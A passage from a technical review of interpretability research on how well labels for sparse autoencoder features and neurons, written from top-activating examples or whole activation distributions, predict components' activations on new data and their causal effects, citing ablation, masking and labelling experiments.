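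The largest obstacle to applying these figures to language models is that SAE features are zero on nearly all tokens. Ablating a feature on those tokens does nothing, so a small fraction of all tokens can account for its entire effect. The invented component from the first section is active on 0.1% of tokens, so the top 0.2% of tokens would have a Top Impact of 100%. A useful version of the measure for SAE features would count only active tokens and calculate how much of the effect comes from the top tenth of them, which for the invented component are the bridge names.

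### Masking part of a component's range

A researcher can remove only the activations within a chosen range, instead of removing a component everywhere and sorting the effects afterwards. La Rosa and colleagues did this in an image classifier, using the five groups of activations for which their method produces a separate formula. They set the activations in one group to zero and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

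| Activations set to zero | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Weakest group | 9.7% |
| Second group | 12.9% |
| Middle group | 12.3% |
| Fourth group | 11.6% |
| Strongest group | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

They conclude that the full range of activations affects the network's decisions. The groups have similar figures but contain different numbers of activations, and the weakest groups are probably the largest because weak activations are so common. Removing only the top 0.5% changed nearly as many predictions as removing the entire strongest group. As in ResNet-50, an individual strong activation seems to matter much more than an individual weak one, though the weaker ones still matter in total.

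Removing the weakest activations changed almost one prediction in ten, even though most of the weakest ranges had no specific concept, as described earlier. An input label based on top examples would omit this effect, and one based on the whole distribution would give no useful information about it.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes similar experiments on language models, but defines the activation ranges by concept instead of by strength. For a topic such as sports, the method selects the neurons with the largest average activations on sports articles, ignoring the sign. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each neuron's activations on those articles, and sets the neuron to zero only when its activation lies between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. This range includes nearly all of the neuron's activations on sports articles. The paper compares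 this method with setting the same neurons to zero on every input.

The model sorted news stories into four topics and encyclopedia articles into fourteen categories. An ideal intervention would make the model fail on the chosen topic without affecting its accuracy on the others. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Chosen topic, whole neurons | Chosen topic, range only | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, range only |
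|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Masking the range damaged the chosen topic almost as much as masking whole neurons. It damaged the other topics less in both GPT-2 and Llama, though the damage in Llama was still severe. Overlap between the ranges probably explains much of the difference between the two models. On the encyclopedia task, two categories' activations overlapped by less than a quarter in 67% of comparisons for GPT-2 but only 27% for Llama.

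The effect on ordinary text was larger. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Setting whole neurons to zero for a news topic raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while range masking raised it only to 8.0. The activations outside the chosen topic's range therefore contribute a lot to predicting ordinary text, and a label such as "sports" wouldn't describe that contribution.

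The same test on SAE features is more relevant to current practice. It used Gemma 2 2B on the encyclopedia task, with about 81 features per category from a 16,000-feature SAE and 59 from a 65,000-feature one. In the smaller SAE, masking whole features raised perplexity by 9.5 and lowered accuracy on the other categories by 16.9 points, while masking only the ranges raised perplexity by 1.0 and lowered accuracy by 14.0 points. In the larger SAE, masking whole features raised perplexity by 6.2 and lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, while masking only the ranges raised perplexity by 0.3 and lowered accuracy by 9.8 points. Even features chosen for their strong response to one category seem to matter on quite different text.

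These experiments don't show whether strong or weak activations produce that effect, because a topic's range can lie anywhere in a component's distribution. Masking a range also changes fewer activations than masking a whole component, so it would probably do less damage even if the range had nothing to do with the topic. Masking an equal number of activations outside the range would be a fairer comparison.

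### Removing weak SAE activations

Defenders of top examples can point to a different kind of experiment, in which deleting an SAE's weak activations changes little. Templeton and colleagues found that this didn't make the reconstruction much worse. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a forum post, also measured how well a language model predicted text when it ran on the altered reconstruction. Deleting weak activations halved the number of active features per token and raised the model's average loss by about 0.08, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each correct next token by about 0.92. That increase is modest given that half of all activations were removed, but the weak activations weren't pure noise, since deleting them made both the reconstruction and the predictions worse.

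The post compared three ways to decide what counts as weak:

- Delete activations below a set percentage of the feature's maximum, such as 10%.
- Delete the lowest share of each feature's activations, such as the bottom tenth.
- Delete activations below one fixed value for all features, such as 0.1.

The fixed cut-off worked best, which makes the result less useful for choosing labels. Some features have activations about ten times as large as others on average. A fixed cut-off could delete most activations of a feature that never rises above 0.2 and almost none of a feature that reaches 50. The second feature might be active mostly on text its label doesn't fit, and the experiment would have left nearly all of those activations in place.

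Many newer SAEs build in such deletions by keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that these SAEs improved on earlier ones in reconstruction error, and improved more in how well the language model predicted text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design in which features carry over activity from earlier tokens. This design still reconstructed as well as standard SAEs with the same number of activations per token when only its largest activations were kept, because most of the others were small leftovers. Both results suggest that a model can do without many small activations. But both methods compare different features on the same token, so an activation near the bottom of its own feature's range can be kept because the other features are even weaker.

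Keeping too few activations can also damage the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an SAE that allows too few active features per token mixes concepts that often occur together. Forcing an SAE to drop weak activations during training could therefore make its features harder to label.

Reconstruction error can miss what affects the model's behavior. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested the 50 features with the largest ablation effects in each of nine language models, splitting each feature's contribution into a part along the direction in which the model's activations vary most and a part at right angles to it. Removing only the part at right angles left the reconstruction along the main direction unchanged, but still produced 71% to 107% of the effect of removing the whole feature. A small reconstruction error can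 also substantially worsen a model's performance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that running GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a measurement of how an SAE feature's effect on ordinary text divides between its strong and weak activations. The nearest evidence compares inputs that should activate a feature strongly with inputs that should not. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten GPT-2 features, each of which responds to a particular name, on sentences where the model has to choose between two people. When the correct name was the one a feature responds to, ablating that feature lowered the name's lead over the other by 0.67 in the model's raw scores. Ablation had essentially no effect on other prompts.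 This shows that the features' effects are specific on this task, but it doesn't measure the effect of thousands of weak activations elsewhere.

Activation alone doesn't determine how much a feature matters, so one can't fill the gap by assuming that a feature's effect is proportional to its activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compared features that recur across tasks with other features that were active about as often and as strongly. Ablating the recurring features lowered accuracy more than ablating the others in all twelve combinations of task and SAE type.

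A feature's influence, meaning the effect of one unit of its activation, can also vary between prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the estimated effect of an ablation into a part due to the feature's average activation and a part due to how activation and influence vary together. The second part was larger in 52% of the 46 estimates for GPT-2 and 17% of the 23 estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, though both samples are small. Multiplying a feature's average activation by its average influence would therefore often misestimate the ablation's effect.

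The missing experiment would have four steps:

1. Record a feature's activations over a large sample of ordinary text and sort the nonzero ones into deciles.
2. Set the activations in one decile to zero, leaving the rest of the feature and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.
3. Measure the change in the model's predictions for the next token and for later ones, with and without regard to sign.
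4. Repeat for every decile, and again with random directions of the same size to see how much any small disturbance would change.

For the invented component, the top decile contains all the bridge names. If the component's effect on a word's score is proportional to its activation, the top decile should account for 69% of the total change in that score. If the researcher measured KL divergence instead, the top decile's share would be about 98%, provided the changes in probability were small. If an activation of 1 has no effect on later layers, the top decile would account for the whole effect by either measure, and "bridges" would describe all the inputs on which the component makes a difference.

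The experiment would need a lot of text, because single features often have tiny effects. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports ablating 300 SAE features one at a time and measuring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The average change was 0.0125 percentage points. Splitting such a small effect into ten parts would take many more examples than measuring the whole effect, so it would make sense to start with features that have large effects, such as those for names in GPT-2.

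## Whether labels hold on new data

A researcher writes a label after looking at one dataset, then relies on it when the model runs on other inputs. The label "bridges", for example, is useful only if it still describes the component's behavior on text the researcher never saw. Many labels have failed such tests, and the reasons matter when choosing whether to base labels on top examples or on the whole activation distribution.

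### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that labels may not hold on new data in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model whose last layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They then found the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in different collections of text.

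| Text | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and describe a historical event |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a pocket or a case |

Each pattern is so clear that someone with only one of these collections would probably have stopped there.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted anything the sentences shared. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Some of the top examples belonged to neurons, and others to random directions, which are random mixtures of all 768 numbers.

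| Where the ten sentences came from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in randomly selected sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns they found. But they found patterns as often for random directions, which nobody would expect to represent concepts, as for neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. The patterns also changed from one text collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

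The samples are small, and some annotators found patterns almost three times as often as others. BERT's "neurons" are also easy to criticize because no function such as ReLU acts on them, so Elhage and colleagues wouldn't call them neurons. The result is weaker evidence against SAE features, but the same control is worth running on them.

### Why every direction has a pattern

BERT produces similar activations for sentences with similar content, and the activations for each collection of text occupy their own region of the space of possible activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier that usually identified a sentence's collection from its activations.

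Suppose each collection is a town where people on the same street have similar jobs. The ten northernmost houses in one town are probably on the same street, so a visitor might find ten bakers there and conclude that north means baking. In the next town, the northernmost street might be full of lawyers. The visitor would find some pattern in every compass direction, just as the annotators did in random directions.

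Unusual sentences make the illusion worse. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others supplied 48% of the top examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10%, so unusual sentences weren't the only cause.

A label based on a neuron's full range of activations can still fail on new data if all the examples came from one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each neuron's range of activations into fifths and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. This is a strict test, and only about 0.5% of pairs would pass it if the datasets were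 unrelated, so some neurons do seem to track the same words across datasets. But most of the trends found in one dataset were missing from at least one other.

A label based on the whole distribution can be less stable than one based on top examples, because it depends on how common each topic is. In the original dataset, the invented component is active on 100 of 125 bridge names and 900 of 9,000 tokens of travel writing. Suppose the same model is run on a million tokens of engineering journals, which include 12,500 bridge names and 90 tokens of travel writing. If the component is active on the same share of each, it will be active on 10,000 bridge names and 9 tokens of travel writing, so the label would change from travel writing to bridge names.

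| | Original dataset | Engineering journals |
|---|---|---|
| Active on bridge names | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Active on travel writing | 900 tokens | 9 tokens |
| Specificity of "travel writing" | 90% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity of "travel writing" | 10% | 10% |
| Specificity of "bridges" | 10% | 99.9% |
| Sensitivity of "bridges" | 80% | 80% |

The label from the whole distribution changes from "travel writing" to "bridges", although the component hasn't changed. The label from top examples is "bridges" both times, but it would change too if a dataset had no bridge names. Sensitivity is the same in both datasets because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so it's a better figure to carry from one dataset to another.

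### Writing new text to test a feature

The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues, described in the first section, also uses text that the researcher didn't have when choosing a label. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read fifteen short passages that activated the feature, ten of them top examples, and wrote ten similar passages.

The language model received no labels. In early trials, adding a label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Leaving labels out also means that a bad label can't cause a low score.

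Some new passages might fail to activate a feature because they are poor matches for its real examples, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare passages with those examples. The raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the features, not the passages.

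Only about 6% of the features with convincing labels were active on half or fewer of the new passages. Each score is rough because it comes from only ten passages. A feature with a true sensitivity of 80% would score 50% or less about 3% of the time by chance, but chance can't explain the features that scored 20% or less. The true share of insensitive features may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that stopped being active when the text was shortened. In the largest SAEs, which have a million features, these exclusions removed 79% of the features.

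Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, and one likely reason is feature absorption. If one feature covers mathematics and another covers algebra, the SAE can reduce the penalty it incurs for active features by leaving the mathematics feature at zero on algebra. The mathematics feature's active examples would all be about mathematics, however a researcher chose them, and would not show that the feature misses algebra.

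### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Sensitivity tests look for text that contains a concept but fails to activate its feature. The opposite test looks for text that activates the feature without containing the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, ran this opposite test on features that seem to represent reasoning. A common way to find such features is to compare their activations on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary web text. They selected the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

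Step-by-step solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature active only on those words would also show a large difference. To check for this, Ma and colleagues found the words that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination.

That range includes some weak effects, because Ma and colleagues counted any increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations. If activations followed a normal distribution, an increase of 0.2 would mean that a text with the inserted words had a higher activation than one without them only 56% of the time. The share of features with an increase of at least 0.8 ranged from 23% to 66% across their three main models.

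They then examined 248 features that hadn't reacted to the inserted words. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detects and tried to prove that it doesn't detect reasoning. It wrote ordinary text to activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins like a worked solution. It also reworded real reasoning to make the feature almost inactive without changing the meaning. It found counterexamples for every feature, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many were active on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

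Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour such phrases. They model the activations on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. $g$ has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. If the SAE pays a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation, then the average squared length that it keeps from the varying part is at most

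$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With $\lambda = b/2$, the SAE keeps at most 48% of the varying part if it is spread over 16 directions, 5% over 64 and 0.3% over 144. Each piece becomes too small to be worth its penalty. The cue is all in one direction, so if $a = b$, the SAE keeps three quarters of its strength. This is a simplified model of what an SAE does, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate the experiments.

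The test in the second stage is very strict. A capable language model given ten rounds might find counterexamples even for features with good labels, so it would help to know how many features for simple concepts, such as Arabic script, would pass. The result also doesn't show whether the models reason, since Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features.

They also steered three of the features and measured accuracy on two sets of hard questions. The later version of the study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, calls the effect on benchmark performance small. But with one feature turned up, accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. A feature that mostly detects stock phrases can evidently still disrupt the model's answers when researchers set it high.

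When two things always occur together in the data, neither the top examples nor a wider sample can show which one a component responds to. For example, every text in a set of worked solutions contains both reasoning and the phrases that go with it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find or write text that has one without the other.

### Scores for nearly random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a control like the BERT study's in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs in which part of the network kept its random starting values, then labelled and scored 200 features from each. GPT-4o mini wrote each label from up to fifteen top examples, then used it to distinguish 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths from 50 random texts that didn't. Guessing would score 0.50.

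Features from a fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.88 for features whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

Features that stayed "close to random" could still have learned a lot. The limit was a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A feature at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at a right angle to its starting direction. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very close match.

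The SAE with a random encoder is a better control for an input label, because the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Trained features clearly did better, but that 30% is high enough that a score of 0.7 means little for a single feature.

A label can hold on new text even if the feature is random. If a random direction is active mostly on text about measurements, then "measurements" is a correct input label, and it will pass a test on more text of the same kind. Passing doesn't show that the model represents the concept of measurement in that direction, or that the pattern would hold on a different dataset.

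Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they trained recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all of them among the most common. Yet the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. If SAEs trained on real activations behave similarly, many rare concepts have no feature to label, no matter how researchers choose examples.

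### The next ten examples

A small experiment in a forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, suggests that labels written from a feature's strongest examples can fail even on the examples ranked just below them. The experiment used 40 randomly chosen features from a large SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a label for each feature from its top five examples, and a newer Claude model tried to use the label to tell the sixth to fifteenth examples from text that activated other features. The scores were close to chance. Labels based on verbal descriptions of the model's activations, instead of on the text, did no better.

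One feature got a label about Redbubble, a website for selling printed designs. The feature's top three examples all mentioned the site. The fourth looked like a page from a shop selling honey, the seventh described a bug fix, and the eighth was about an Indian forest bandit.

The author suspects that either the labels or the tests were flawed, and later called the split between the top five examples and the next ten inadequate. There is good reason to suspect the tests. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from top examples do well on strongly active text, and Korznikov and colleagues got scores of 0.90 with fifteen top examples. Near-chance results on the next ten would therefore be surprising if those examples also activated the feature strongly. But the author required only fifteen active examples per feature, so for rare features the fifteenth may have been weak. Five examples may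 also be too few when three of them can come from pages about the same website.

The problem in the Redbubble case could lie in either the label or the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help researchers decide which, using examples from four levels of activation and labels from three language models. The tool sorts features into five groups.

| Group | What is wrong | What a researcher can do |
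|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | Keep the label |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | Write a new label |
| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic or tone | Write a new label |
| Noisy activation | The examples have nothing in common | Discard the feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Retrain the SAE |

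Kim and colleagues show two features that are both active on words beginning with *sta*. "Words beginning with *sta*" would look like a good label for either one, whether a researcher used top examples or a wider sample, but neither feature would activate on the words that activate the other. A researcher has to compare features with each other to notice this.

Some labels carry over to new text. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B with a label about hallucination (a model making things up). The label came from one dataset, but it also fitted the top examples from the SAE's training text. GPT-5 then used the label to predict the feature's activation on 24 new cases, and its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67. Eight of those cases were top examples, which makes a high correlation easier to get,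 and the result covers only one feature.

### Fresh images for vision labels

Image networks allow a more direct test, because a researcher can collect many pictures of the labelled object and count how often the unit is active on them and on other pictures. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, this way on about 720,000 photographs. Of the 60 photographs that most activated one unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so the unit counted as a monarch detector by an earlier standard, which required three-quarters of the top 60 to show the same object.

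The collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so a cut-off at the top 60 caught only 5% of them, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues then looked for the cut-off that best balanced missed monarchs against false alarms. About 99% of the photographs that activated the unit at or above that level showed something other than a monarch.

The 99% false alarm rate makes the unit seem worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. A unit active on 90% of monarchs and just 10% of other photographs would still have a false alarm rate above 98%. The unit does distinguish monarchs from most other things, and Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown visual pattern that is more common in monarchs. The label from top examples is too narrow, and a better one would have to name that pattern.

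They also tested three units that *Network Dissection*'s scores had ranked as the best bus detectors in their networks. Their bus labels came from a different collection of images. On ImageNet, buses appeared in fewer than three-quarters of each unit's top 60 photographs.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) labels a neuron with a Wikipedia category that separates the images that activate it strongly from those that barely activate it. To test each label, the researchers searched Google Images for it and accepted it if at least 80% of these new pictures activated the neuron. Labels for 20 of the network's 64 neurons passed.

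This procedure checks only sensitivity, so a neuron that is active on everything would pass. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) therefore counted how often pictures of other things activated the same neurons at several cut-offs.

| Neuron and label | Pictures of the label, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
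|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43, central reservation | 96% | 85% | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| 0, building | 89% | 72% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 22, skyscraper | 99% | 55% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 62, buffet | 84% | 33% | 12% | 4% | 1% |

The 2023 paper gives some of the same percentages for activations above 80% of the maximum, but that can't be right. One neuron's activation averaged 4.17 on its own pictures, which is too low if 91% of them exceeded 8.72.

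These labels fit strong activations well and weak ones badly, as one would expect, since they were made from strong activations. The fact that neuron 43 activates, however weakly or strongly, is almost no evidence of whether the picture shows a central reservation, the strip that divides a road. Some activations counted as false may be correct, because the other pictures came from searches for other neurons' labels, including "road", and a picture of a road may show a central reservation.

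Error rates don't always hold on new data. In another collection of images, 26% of pictures without a buffet activated neuron 62 above 20% of its maximum, compared with 12% of such pictures from Google. Combining neurons worked better than using any single one. Requiring neurons 22, 54 and 63 all to be active still identified 95% of skyscrapers but cut false activations from 55% to 29%.

### Closely matched images

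Random pictures, like random text, are a weak test of a label. If a neuron responds to cartons and most of its top images show cats sitting in cartons, the wrong label "cat" will pass a test against random pictures. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) instead pair each top image with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. For a cat in a carton, that might be a cat on a sofa.

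Their method represents each image as a list of numbers, $\phi$, from a model that matches images with text. It then removes from the top image $x^+$ what it shares with its partner $x^-$:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The angle brackets denote the similarity between the two images, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract. Suppose the first number stands for carton and the second for cat, the top image is (0.6, 0.8), and its partner is (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" is the better match, by 0.8 to 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is (0.6, 0), and the label becomes "carton".

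Older methods labelled one real feature "spider" because nearly all its top images showed spiders. The new method chose "spider web", and pictures of webs activated the feature much more strongly than pictures of spiders. To test labels more widely, Bouanani and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of each label and measured the average activation as a share of the component's maximum. In ResNet-50, the new labels reached 34%, compared with 31% for both CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations.

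The subtraction can also remove too much. A feature for elephants got the label "elephant tree", a kind of plant, because the paired images showed other animals in the same habitat and the method removed everything related to animals. Halving $\gamma$ changed the label to "African elephant". In a network for detecting skin cancer, the paired images were so similar that full subtraction did worse than some older methods. Half subtraction did best there when the candidate labels also came from matched images.

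Matched images make a label from top examples better at activating the component strongly, but they don't make it describe typical activations. Bouanani and colleagues measured the correlation between labels and activations over all the held-out photographs. Linear Explanations, which fits the full range of activations, did best at 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the new method.

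## Whether what activates a component matches what it does

A label can correctly predict what activates a component in new text and still be a poor guide to what the component does. "Bridges" might predict the invented component's strong activations on every dataset anyone tries, but a researcher would still be surprised that the component makes the model invite people to visit. The more often this happens, the less we can infer about a component's effects from a label based on its inputs, whether those inputs come from its strong or typical activations.

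### Selectivity and the damage from ablation

Researchers compared inputs and effects in image classifiers before they did so in language models. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a class selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{rest}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit active only on cats scores 1. They then ablated units and measured how much accuracy the network lost. The most selective units, which would have been the easiest to label, were generally no more important than the others.

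Overall accuracy is a coarse measure of what a unit does. If a unit matters for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ablating it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that ablating a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes. A unit labelled "cat" may therefore matter for recognizing cats even if ablating it barely changes overall accuracy.

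Some features in language models are also highly selective but have small effects. *From Correlation to Cause* compares selectivity and effect for its ten GPT-2 name features. Each feature is strongly active when its name is the right answer and much less active when the same name is the wrong answer. The selectivity ratio is the first activation divided by the second. For example, "Mary" is the right answer in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The features for Sid and Eve had ratios of 321 and 165, but ablating them lowered the right name's lead by 0.34 and 0.30. The features for Jane, Tom and Mary had ratios between 9 and 19, and ablating them lowered the lead by about 1. Across all ten features, the correlation between ratio and effect was −0.56.

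This correlation is weak evidence that selective features matter less. With ten features, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The measured effects are also unstable, since a second test in the same paper gives Sid's feature an effect of 0.85. And the ratio becomes very large when the lower activation is close to zero, even if the higher one is weak. It is safer to conclude that an extreme ratio doesn't guarantee a large effect.

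With the fifteen most selective features ablated together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has other routes to the answer. That may well be true, but the top ten features belong to ten different names. Ablating Sid's feature does nothing to a prompt about Mary, so the ablation probably removed only one or two features relevant to each prompt. Removing every feature for a single name would be a better test.

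Changing the prompts to "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to" also weakened the features' effects. All ten features remained strongly active on their names, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Checking only the input labels would not have revealed this drop.

### GPT-4's labels for neurons

Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first checked whether the labels matched the inputs that activate the neurons, using 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. In the terms used here, the labels had an average sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 50%, so half of the strings that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and on a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

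For the causal test, they picked common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of all the labels. Each concept had tasks that depend on it, such as naming the capital of a country or putting a verb in the past tense. They ranked the neurons in a layer in three ways:

- at random
- by GPT-4's confidence that the neuron's label was the concept
- by how closely the neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test prompts

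They then copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. They did better on numbers. The third ranking did far better than the other two on every task. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons accounted for about 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

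The third ranking also uses only activations, so these results show that GPT-4's labels left out much of the useful information, not that inputs are useless for predicting effects. The comparison favours the third ranking because it used activations from the same prompts as the test. Even so, labels that are wrong about half of a neuron's inputs were unlikely to identify the neurons that matter.

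### Testing labels at both ends

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels on a much larger scale, looking at both what activates a component and what the component does. They used 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the instruction-trained version of Llama. Some of the SAEs were trained on the output of a single part of a layer, and others on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

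In their input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro is given a label and writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge model sees three sets of texts and uses the label to pick the set produced by steering the component, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test for three groups of SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels from top examples, from the output words found by VocabProj or TokenChange, or from all of this evidence at once. The last row shows results for the three separate labels joined end to end.

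| Evidence for the label | Llama, single layers: input / output | GPT-2, residual stream: input / output | GPT-2, single layers: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All evidence, one label | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
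| Three labels joined | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

Labels from top examples predicted inputs far better than labels from output words did. On the output test, labels from output words did better, but by a much smaller margin, and in GPT-2's residual stream they had no advantage. The advantage was clearer in Gemma's residual stream, where VocabProj's labels passed 56.5% of the time, TokenChange's 54.9% and those from top examples 49.2%. Labels from top examples therefore give some information about effects in most of these groups, but in GPT-2's single layers they did no better than guessing.

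Combining the evidence usually improved labels on both the input and output tests. The explainer model wrote better input labels when it was also given the output words, which suggests that the words a feature promotes often give a clue to what activates it. This overlap varies a great deal. Labels written only from output words passed the input test 53.1% of the time in Gemma's residual stream, 3.5 points below labels written from top examples, but only about 7% of the time in GPT-2's single layers.

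Neurons have higher input scores, at 85.6% for top examples and 71.2% for VocabProj, but these are not comparable with the scores for features. A neuron usually has a nonzero activation on any sentence, so even a wrong label has a roughly even chance of passing. When an SAE feature's label is wrong, the feature is usually at zero on all ten sentences, and this tie counts as a failure.

The features that Neuronpedia listed as never active also suggest that what activates a feature overlaps with what it does. Of the 576 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated, 423 needed only a start-of-text marker and one word from the feature's own output list. One feature had an output label about games and players, and a line about "player agency" and "branching narratives" activated it. Trying the same number of words from other features' lists would show how many of these successes came from the match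 between input and output.

### How often the two labels agree

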